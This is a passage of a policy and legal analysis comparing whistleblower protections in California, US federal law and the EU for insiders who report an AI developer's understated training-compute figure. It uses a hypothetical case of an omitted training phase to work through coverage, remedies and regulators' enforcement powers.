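The contractor's protection depends on who pays him. If the developer pays him directly as an independent technician, neither tier clearly covers him, although LawAI thinks that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that he is really an employee. If an agency supplies him, he may have a better claim, because the text of section 1102.5 on FindLaw extends to certain "client employers", businesses that use workers supplied by a labour contractor. The developer could then be liable for retaliating against him even though the agency pays his wages.

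Section 1102.5 does not require the breach to be the employer's own, so an outside cloud provider is not allowed to punish an employee for reporting that a customer has broken SB 53. But the section does not stop the customer from taking its business elsewhere, which gives the provider a strong reason to discourage such reports.

Location may exclude more workers than any of these distinctions. According to LawAI, the Labor Code covers only people whose employment contracts are governed by California law. Developers build many of their largest clusters outside the state, as xAI did in Memphis, so technicians who watched a California company's model train for three months could fall outside both tiers.

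### The dispute over the narrower text

An earlier version of the bill covered contractors. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, lists their removal among several changes lawmakers made to answer opponents. Outside auditors and red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave, lost protection as a result. Lawmakers also dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

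The auditors could have asked to see training records. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to assess whether customers intended to train a model large enough for the bill to cover. The operators' staff would then have had a reason to record what a large customer was doing.

Industry groups thought that even the amended whistleblower provisions went too far. In a letter that the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet argue that existing law already protects employees who report illegal conduct at AI companies. They prefer a clear line between lawful and unlawful conduct. They say that researchers often disagree about which experiments are dangerous, so a right to report "substantial danger" leaves both employers and employees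 unsure what it covers.

This argument has some force for reports about catastrophic risk, but less for reports about compute, where SB 53 already sets a numerical threshold and the employee alleges a breach of law. The groups are right that section 1102.5 provides most of the protection in such cases. But it does not cover independent contractors, and the groups give no reason in their letter to think that a contractor's evidence about a training run would be less clear than an employee's.

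LawAI sees one advantage in limiting the second tier to safety staff, who can probably judge risks best and will make better-informed reports. But the limit excludes some of the best witnesses to misreported compute. An employee who assesses whether a model could help build a weapon may never see a scheduler log.

Luskin calls SB 53's definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and predicts endless litigation over terms such as "foreseeable" and "materially contribute". She adds that the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion will discourage people with reasonable concerns. These objections are persuasive for an engineer who fears that a model is dangerous, but one who reports that a transparency report is missing does not need to show any danger. Luskin also finds it unclear what rights remain for employees who are not covered, but SB 53 expressly preserves their right to report breaches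 of its provisions under section 1102.5.

LawAI also objects that SB 53 does not protect whistleblowers' relatives, even though couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 already forbids employers from punishing an employee for being related to a whistleblower, so the gap is smaller when the report concerns a breach of law. The section also protects employees from retaliation by a new employer for reports they made in an earlier job, which is useful in an industry where people often move between a few companies.

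### Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and the press

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports it protects, or to enter into contracts that stop them from using section 1102.5. For other employees, section 1102.5 forbids employers to have a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports, but does not mention contracts. A cluster operator who is not a covered employee could still argue that a confidentiality agreement amounts to such a policy, but the statutory text supports covered employees more clearly.

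Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty, because section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secret information. A tip about compute may depend on such information, including the model's size and the amount of training data. An engineer who sends the Attorney General a training configuration could give her employer a lawful, or at least arguable, ground for dismissing her. She would take less risk if she named the model, the cluster and the dates, and let the Attorney General demand the files.

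SB 53's own sections contain no such exception, so covered status could matter a great deal to someone who holds documents. Federal law gives both groups some protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields employees and contractors from liability under trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. It does not give them their jobs back if they are fired.

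Section 1102.5 has another exception for communications between lawyers and clients. A few managers and lawyers might decide that a model falls below the threshold, and much of what they write to one another could be privileged. The exception would then remove protection from some of the few people who know both the true total and the figure the company relied on. It does not affect an engineer who learned of the second phase by working on it, because the fact that the training took place does not become privileged when someone mentions it to a lawyer.

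SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a developer trained a model for a defence agency under a contract that forbade disclosure, the contract might override an employee's rights under the new sections.

LawAI notes that neither tier explicitly protects someone who goes to a newspaper, even when the danger is immediate. Most of the anonymous disclosures that AIWI collected from the AI industry reached the public through journalists, so an insider who did the same would give up the protection they would have had by writing to the Attorney General. SB 53 also allows covered employees to report to a "federal authority" but does not define the term, and both LawAI and Luskin doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress.

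### What California could do with a tip

Employees can call a whistleblower hotline run by the Attorney General's office, which must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. The office and that authority must both keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. LawAI says the external channels have no confidentiality requirements, which seems too broad given the hotline's rules. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. A tip from a cluster operator who is not a covered employee does not get this exemption, though others may apply.

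After receiving a tip, the Attorney General's office would have to establish how much compute the developer used. SB 53 gives the office no express power to inspect a cluster or demand a compute calculation, so the office would have to rely on its general powers to investigate and sue. It would also need someone who can read scheduler logs and knows why a cancelled job may contain most of the useful training. LawAI argues that both the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services need access to specialist expertise, and that the latter has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

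Even a proven case might cost the developer little. Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which apply to large frontier developers. If the invented developer had annual revenue of $400 million, it would still break the law by failing to publish a transparency report, but the penalties would not apply to it. With revenue above $500 million, it would face at most $1 million per violation, about 1.2% of the $83 million that the omitted phase cost. Several violations or a loss of reputation could raise the total cost.

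The industry groups consider even a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and they asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. This would help a developer that had honestly miscounted its synthetic data, but it would also let a dishonest one wait for a tip and then publish the missing report without penalty.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the tips from covered employees that the office has reviewed. This should give the first official indication of how often safety staff use the law. The report need not count tips from other employees, so a cluster operator's tip about training compute might never appear in it.

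### Other states and the bills in Congress

New York may offer contractors more protection than California. LawAI finds New York's general whistleblower law broader than California's because it extends beyond employees and covers substantial dangers to public health or safety as well as breaches of law. New York also has a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. According to WXXI News (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November 2026. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as protecting both employees and contractors, but New York finalised the law later, so that description may not match the final version.

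Illinois also has a frontier safety law, which began as SB 315. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects employees who report suspected breaches of state or federal law to a government agency, so an employee who reports a breach of the frontier law need not rely only on that law's own provisions. Utah may follow. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill he withdrew earlier in 2026. The bill would require safety protocols and incident reports and protect employees who disclose problems.

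The main federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would cover workers in all these states. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and its official record shows that it went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

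The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a summary of the bill, says that they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own superiors. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, according to the summary. Luskin adds that the bill would void arbitration agreements. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that AI companies' severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from approaching the federal government, and reports that 22 groups had written in support of the bill.

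The bill has a gap for training compute. As Legal 500 describes it, workers could report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law on the development or use of AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. An engineer who found that her employer had evaded California's threshold would have found a breach of state law, so the bill might not cover her report unless the concealed run also created a danger or broke a federal rule.

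The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate had passed by May 2026, would pay people for tips about breaches of chip export controls. An insider might qualify for a reward by reporting that a developer had trained a model on smuggled chips, but would not qualify by reporting only that it had misreported a run on lawfully bought chips. As of 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) did not name the act among the bills it listed as sources of export-control language for the annual defence bill.

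### Whether federal law could override California's

SB 53 remained in force in early December 2026, and Congress had passed no law to override state rules on AI. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can displace conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute and reports EPIC's view that the president and the commission cannot cancel state laws on their own.

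Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most relevant bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill came from a broader draft that would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* notes that the draft also included whistleblower protections.

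In November, Trahan proposed a revised version that would instead set a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in place. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because Republicans will still hold the White House.

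If Congress replaced SB 53's transparency duties with federal ones, California's first tier of protection, section 1102.5, could survive. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would preserve state laws that apply generally, and section 1102.5 applies to every industry and covers breaches of federal statutes. It could then protect an engineer who reported that her employer had evaded the federal threshold. Covered employees would lose more, because the second tier protects reports of breaches only if they concern SB 53's own duties. The bill would also require independent verification organisations to review developers, which would give insiders another place to report their doubts, though not necessarily protection for doing so.

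### When investors have received the false figure

Securities law offers a reward that SB 53 does not, but only if the false figure misled investors and was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Suppose the invented developer tells prospective investors that it trained its model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP for $111 million, when the true cost was $194 million. Investors who value the company for its cheap training would probably care about the difference. If the developer gave the figure only to the AI Office, an employee would need to find another statement that misled investors.

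A developer may want regulators to think that it used little compute, and investors to think that it has an enormous cluster in constant use. An employee who saw both accounts could report the contradiction without knowing which figure was right. If the developer is promoting its efficiency, though, a low figure pleases both regulators and investors. The investor presentation attributed to Anthropic included a chart of rising compute multipliers, which suggests that efficiency claims can help to sell shares, though nothing indicates that the chart was false.

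The ban on securities fraud applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones. The SEC's reward programme is open to contractors and suppliers too. It pays 10% to 30% of the penalty, so a data-centre technician whose information led to a $20 million penalty could receive between $2 million and $6 million, compared with no reward under SB 53.

Protection against retaliation is narrower than eligibility for a reward. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the reward programme, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer at a private company who tells her manager first, as insiders commonly do, would lack that protection if the company dismissed her before she contacted the SEC. California law might still protect her, since securities fraud violates a federal statute.

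The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects reports to a superior, a federal agency or a member of Congress, but it mainly covers listed companies. Its whistleblower section concerns fraud and breaches of securities rules, so it would protect an employee who reported a false statement to shareholders but not one who reported a missing transparency report. The industry groups that opposed parts of SB 53 nevertheless cited the Act as protection for people who report dangers to public safety. Luskin notes that an employee who wins a case under the Act can recover lost pay with interest, other damages and her former seniority.

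Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are already listed, so their employees can rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act if they reasonably believe that a false compute figure has deceived shareholders. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the Act to employees of private contractors that work for listed companies, so a cloud provider's technician may also be protected. But at companies the size of Alphabet and Meta, an omitted phase costing $83 million would be a tiny share of annual spending, and an employee would find it hard to argue that the cost alone mattered to shareholders.

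## Protection under EU rules

An engineer who reports the hypothetical developer's false declaration from an office in Paris has stronger legal protection than a colleague who reports it from San Francisco. EU law protects contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, makes retaliation easier to prove, and allows people to reveal trade secrets when a report requires it. But it covers few of the people who train the largest models, because most leading developers are American or Chinese.

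### How the AI Act uses the Whistleblower Directive

The AI Act has almost no whistleblower rules of its own. Its Article 87, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its national law.

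Until August 2026, the Directive did not automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). This changed on 2 August, when Article 87 of the Act began to apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that entered into force six days earlier, postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems but not Article 87. One of its recitals restates 2 August as the Act's general starting date, and an unofficial guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists 11 changes to the Act, none of them to Article 87.

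Protection can still vary from country to country, because a directive applies to employers mainly through national law. The Directive's annex lists the EU laws it covers. The EU added the Digital Markets Act and its regulation on crypto-assets to the annex when it passed them, but it did not do this for the AI Act. A national law that copies the annex may therefore not mention the AI Act. A judge could read Article 87 as filling the gap, but a dismissed engineer might have to go to court to find out whether it does. The problem should be smaller in countries that protect reports about a wider range of laws. According to JD Supra, a large majority of member states have extended the Directive's protection to other areas of national law.

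All 27 member states now have whistleblower laws, but the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) reported in April that none fully complied with the Directive. The EU's Court of Justice has fined some states for passing their laws late, but the Commission has not yet taken action over the laws' content. The Whistleblowing International Network's *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (2026) finds persistent gaps in remedies, which a dismissed employee would need most.

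It is less clear which countries lag on AI in particular. In a guide to the Directive for people who work in AI, written around July 2025, Koivula and Koch expected some member states to be slow to apply the Directive to the AI Act. They mention that Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not yet designated anyone to receive reports about AI, though it may have done so since.

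### Whom and what the Directive covers

The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work. They include employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the direction of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. Former workers also qualify, and so do job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. The Directive also protects people who help a whistleblower, colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation, and companies that the whistleblower owns or works for.

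The Directive also protects companies, which could matter to cloud providers. In California, an AI developer can stop buying from a provider whose technician reported the developer. The Directive counts ending a contract for goods or services early as retaliation, so the provider might have its own claim and would have less reason to discourage its staff from reporting customers.

A report can concern a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen, or an attempt to conceal one. The breach can be in the whistleblower's own organisation or in another that she deals with through her work. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule also counts as a breach, even if it complies with the rule's wording. Suppose a developer split its training among ten component models only because it thought a gap in the counting rules would let it leave nine of them out of the total. An engineer could report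 this as an attempt to defeat the purpose of the rules.

To qualify for protection, a whistleblower must have had reasonable grounds to believe, when she reported her information, that it was true and fell within the Directive's scope. As in California, the information does not have to turn out to be correct. None of the conditions concerns her motive, so a grudge would not disqualify her. However, member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

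A researcher who has never seen the confidential declaration may find this test hard to meet, because knowing that the second phase took place does not give her reasonable grounds to believe that the developer left it out of that document. The Directive counts reasonable suspicions as information about a breach. An instruction not to mention the second phase to the compliance team would probably support such a suspicion, but general distrust of management would not.

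### Internal channels, outside authorities and the press

A company with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel for reports. It must confirm receipt of a report within seven days and, within a further three months, tell the whistleblower what it is doing about it. Under the Directive, member states are to encourage people to use this channel first if the company can deal with the breach and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation, but whistleblowers may go straight to an outside authority. National authorities must also confirm receipt within seven days, and they have three months to give feedback, or six if the case justifies it.

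An employee who only tells her manager may have less protection. The Directive protects internal reports made through the channels it describes, while section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code expressly protects reports to a superior. The difference could matter because managers are often the first to hear a concern.

The Directive can also protect people who go to the press, which neither tier of Californian law explicitly does. A whistleblower may make her information public if she has reported it to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit. She may go public without reporting first if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The same applies if she reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because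 someone may destroy the evidence.

An engineer with evidence of a false compute figure would struggle to meet the danger condition, since the figure itself injures nobody. She might more easily meet the condition about evidence, because a developer can delete logs and checkpoints. But a newspaper article would alert the developer, which could then delete them, while a private tip might let an authority secure the records first. Her claim to protection would be stronger if she reported to an authority and waited. Koivula and Koch add that member states have implemented this part of the Directive differently and often treat publication as a last resort.

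### Proof of retaliation and trade secrets

A whistleblower who goes to court under the Directive has to show that she made a report and suffered a detriment, such as dismissal, a worse performance review or a place on an industry blacklist. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds. Under SB 53, an employee must first show that her report probably contributed to the employer's decision. If the invented developer dismissed an engineer eight months after her report, too late for the timing to suggest a connection, a Californian court would want other evidence of a link, while a court applying the Directive would ask the developer to explain the dismissal.

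The presumption of retaliation covers only harm to the whistleblower, so a cloud provider that lost a contract because of its technician's report might have to prove the developer's motive itself.

Member states must provide full compensation and, while a case continues, access to interim remedies. No confidentiality agreement, private arbitration clause or other contract term can waive these rights.

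Trade secrets cause fewer difficulties under the Directive than under section 1102.5. A whistleblower who meets the Directive's conditions may lawfully disclose a trade secret if she has reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to reveal the breach. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. An engineer could therefore send the training configuration for the second phase, which shows the model's size and the amount of data. She could hardly justify sending the model's weights, because nobody needs them to calculate its training compute.

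As in California, communications between lawyers and clients stay confidential. The Directive also leaves classified information to other laws, so it might not cover reports about a model trained for a defence ministry.

### Coverage by role in California and the EU

The table compares the protection for someone who reports the omitted phase to an authority. The second column covers a job governed by Californian law and a report of a breach of SB 53. The third covers a job governed by EU law and a report of a breach of the AI Act.

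| Role | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes, under both tiers | Yes |
| Training engineer or cluster operator | Yes, under section 1102.5; the second tier is uncertain | Yes |
| Finance analyst | Yes, under section 1102.5, if she can identify a breach | Yes, if she has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach |
| Independent contractor | Not clearly | Yes |
| Cloud provider's technician | Against the provider, but not against the developer | Yes, against both |
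| Whistleblower's partner at the same company | Yes, under section 1102.5 | Yes |
| Compliance analyst who refuses to prepare a false figure | Yes, if the figure would lead to a breach of US law | Only if she also reports it |

The EU rules are at least as broad in every row of the table except the last. The Directive defines retaliation as a response to a report or a public disclosure, so it does not cover retaliation for a refusal alone. An analyst in Paris who refused to omit the second phase from the declaration would need to use the company's reporting channel or write to an authority before she could rely on the Directive.

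### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025. According to the European Commission, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models can use it to report possible breaches of the AI Act. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) takes this to include contractors and suppliers as well as employees. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous.

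A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask questions without learning who the whistleblower is. This is particularly useful for training compute, since a first message will often lack details the office needs. If an operator reported 42 million chip-hours, the office could ask which chips the cluster used, what number format the job used and whether the figure included cancelled jobs.

According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days, says within 14 working days whether the case falls within its powers, and gives feedback on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Three months is slightly longer than the 87 days of the omitted phase, so an engineer who reported on the first day might not learn what the office had done until the training had finished.

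AIWI reports that three staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. It calls the AI Office the first EU-level body to accept the Directive's confidentiality standards. AIWI advised the office on drafting the channel's policies, so its praise is not wholly independent. It also says it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

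The AI Office follows these standards voluntarily, because the Directive imposes its duties on national authorities. A person who reports to an EU body receives the same protection against retaliation as one who reports to a national authority. It is less certain that she would still be protected if she went to the press after the AI Office missed its deadline, since the Directive's time limits were written for national authorities. Koivula and Koch, who wrote before the tool existed, thought that reporting through a national authority would probably give the strongest protection. But only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a national authority would have to pass a tip about training compute to the AI Office. A cautious engineer could report to both the national authority and the AI Office.

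The Commission also runs two other channels that, unlike the whistleblower tool, are not anonymous. One accepts complaints about AI systems from any person or company, and the other is for businesses that build products on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* directs insiders to the whistleblower tool instead.

The Commission has published no figures on how many people have used the tool or what they reported. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission any annual statistics they have on reports received by their authorities, but this does not cover reports sent directly to the AI Office. Nobody outside the office can therefore tell whether it has received a tip about training compute.

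### Which duties the false figure breaches

The hypothetical developer has already notified the Commission, because even its declared figure is above the EU threshold. The notification correctly shows that the model crossed the threshold, so it is debatable whether the wrong figure breaches the duty to notify.

The breach of the documentation duty is much clearer, because the entries for compute, training time and energy all leave out the second phase. An engineer in Paris can point to a document that should contain the right number and does not, while her colleague in San Francisco has to base a complaint on the absence of a transparency report.

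A whistleblower's case depends on the developer placing the model on the EU market. Article 2 of the AI Act, in the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An engineer who reports a training run still under way may therefore have to show that a release in Europe was very likely. If the developer kept the model for its own researchers, there might be no breach to report. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the Whistleblower Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

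Providers generally have extra time to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, so a gap in an older model's records may not yet be a breach. If an engineer reported the gap before that time ran out, their protection would depend on having reasonably believed that it was a breach.

### Demanding records and imposing fines

The AI Office can act on a tip by formally requesting documents or information from the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its representative must then reply.

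These requirements create a risk for the whistleblower. A request for the logs of one cluster from March to May would reveal to the developer that there was a whistleblower, and perhaps who it was. The AI Office could protect her by asking for a list of every large job on all the developer's clusters over a year. The developer would then have to include the second phase or send a false list, which would give the office a separate ground for a fine.

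Wilson Sonsini notes that the office prefers to discuss its concerns with the provider in "technical compliance dialogues" before it sends a formal request. These dialogues suit an honest dispute over synthetic data, but they would give a dishonest developer time to delete its logs. The penalty for misleading answers also seems to apply to formal requests, so a developer might risk less by misleading the office in a dialogue. The office therefore has good reason to send a formal request at once when a tip alleges deliberate concealment.

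The AI Office can send requests under Article 91 only to the model's provider. It can ask the provider for its copies of cloud invoices, but it cannot use Article 91 to get them from a cloud company that only rented out the chips. If an employee of the cloud company volunteered the number of chips and the rental dates, the office could compare them with the provider's invoices.

Under Article 92, the office can also demand access to the model, including its source code, to evaluate it. This access could confirm the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. The formula needs both, so the office could not calculate the training compute from the model alone.

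It is doubtful whether the AI Office could send inspectors to a data centre to look for evidence of the second phase. The amendments of July 2026 set out powers, including on-site inspections, over AI systems such as chatbots. The recitals of the official text connect these powers to the AI systems that the office supervises, so a developer could object to an inspection that concerned only how it trained a model. The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, however, describes the powers as applying to providers of general-purpose models.

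The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The 3% limit is the higher one for providers with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules, ignored a request under Article 91 or supplied misleading information. Refusing access to the model can also lead to a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act.

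| Annual turnover | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|
| €400 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million |

If a euro is worth about a dollar, the maximum fine exceeds the $83 million cost of the omitted phase once a developer's annual turnover passes about €2.8 billion. SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation. A fine for one wrong entry in the documentation of a model the developer had otherwise declared would probably be far below the EU maximum, but lying in reply to a formal request should bring a larger one.

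The whistleblower would receive none of a €15 million fine. If the AI Office paid whistleblowers the same 10% to 30% share as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), she would receive between €1.5 million and €4.5 million.

### Staff outside the EU

Anyone with a professional connection to the developer can use the AI Office's tool, wherever they live, but filing a report does not bring them under the Directive. AIWI says the Directive's protection against retaliation depends on whether EU law governs the person's contract. Koivula and Koch interpret the rule more broadly, to include people who work in the EU under a foreign contract and people who work abroad under an EU one, regardless of citizenship.

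Neither reading helps an engineer who lives in San Francisco and has a Californian contract. If the developer identified and dismissed her, she would have no claim under the Directive. Unless she had also reported a breach of US law, she would depend on the AI Office keeping her identity secret. Even if it did, the developer might still identify her if only four people knew what she had reported.

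People do send tips to foreign regulators. AIWI points out that about 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States. However, the SEC pays for successful tips and the AI Office does not, so this figure is of little help in predicting how many engineers in California will contact the AI Office. AIWI suggests that confidentiality, technical expertise and trust in the regulator's powers might persuade them.

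The earlier formula gives a sense of how much the gap could matter. Suppose that 300 people recognise the violation, 20 of whom work under EU law and have a 0.5% chance each of reporting within a year. If the lack of protection lowers the chance to 0.1% for the other 280, the probability of at least one report is

1 − (0.995^20 × 0.999^280) ≈ 32%

The chance of at least one report would be 78% if each of the 300 people had a 0.5% chance of reporting. The assumed drop from 0.5% to 0.1% may be too large, since Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led more employees to expose fraud.

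The people whom EU law does protect may also not know enough to tell whether the compute figure was misreported. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documentation available for the AI Office. The representative's staff can read the declared figure, but they have no reason to know how the chips in an American data centre were used for 87 days. The engineers who do know are mostly in the United States.
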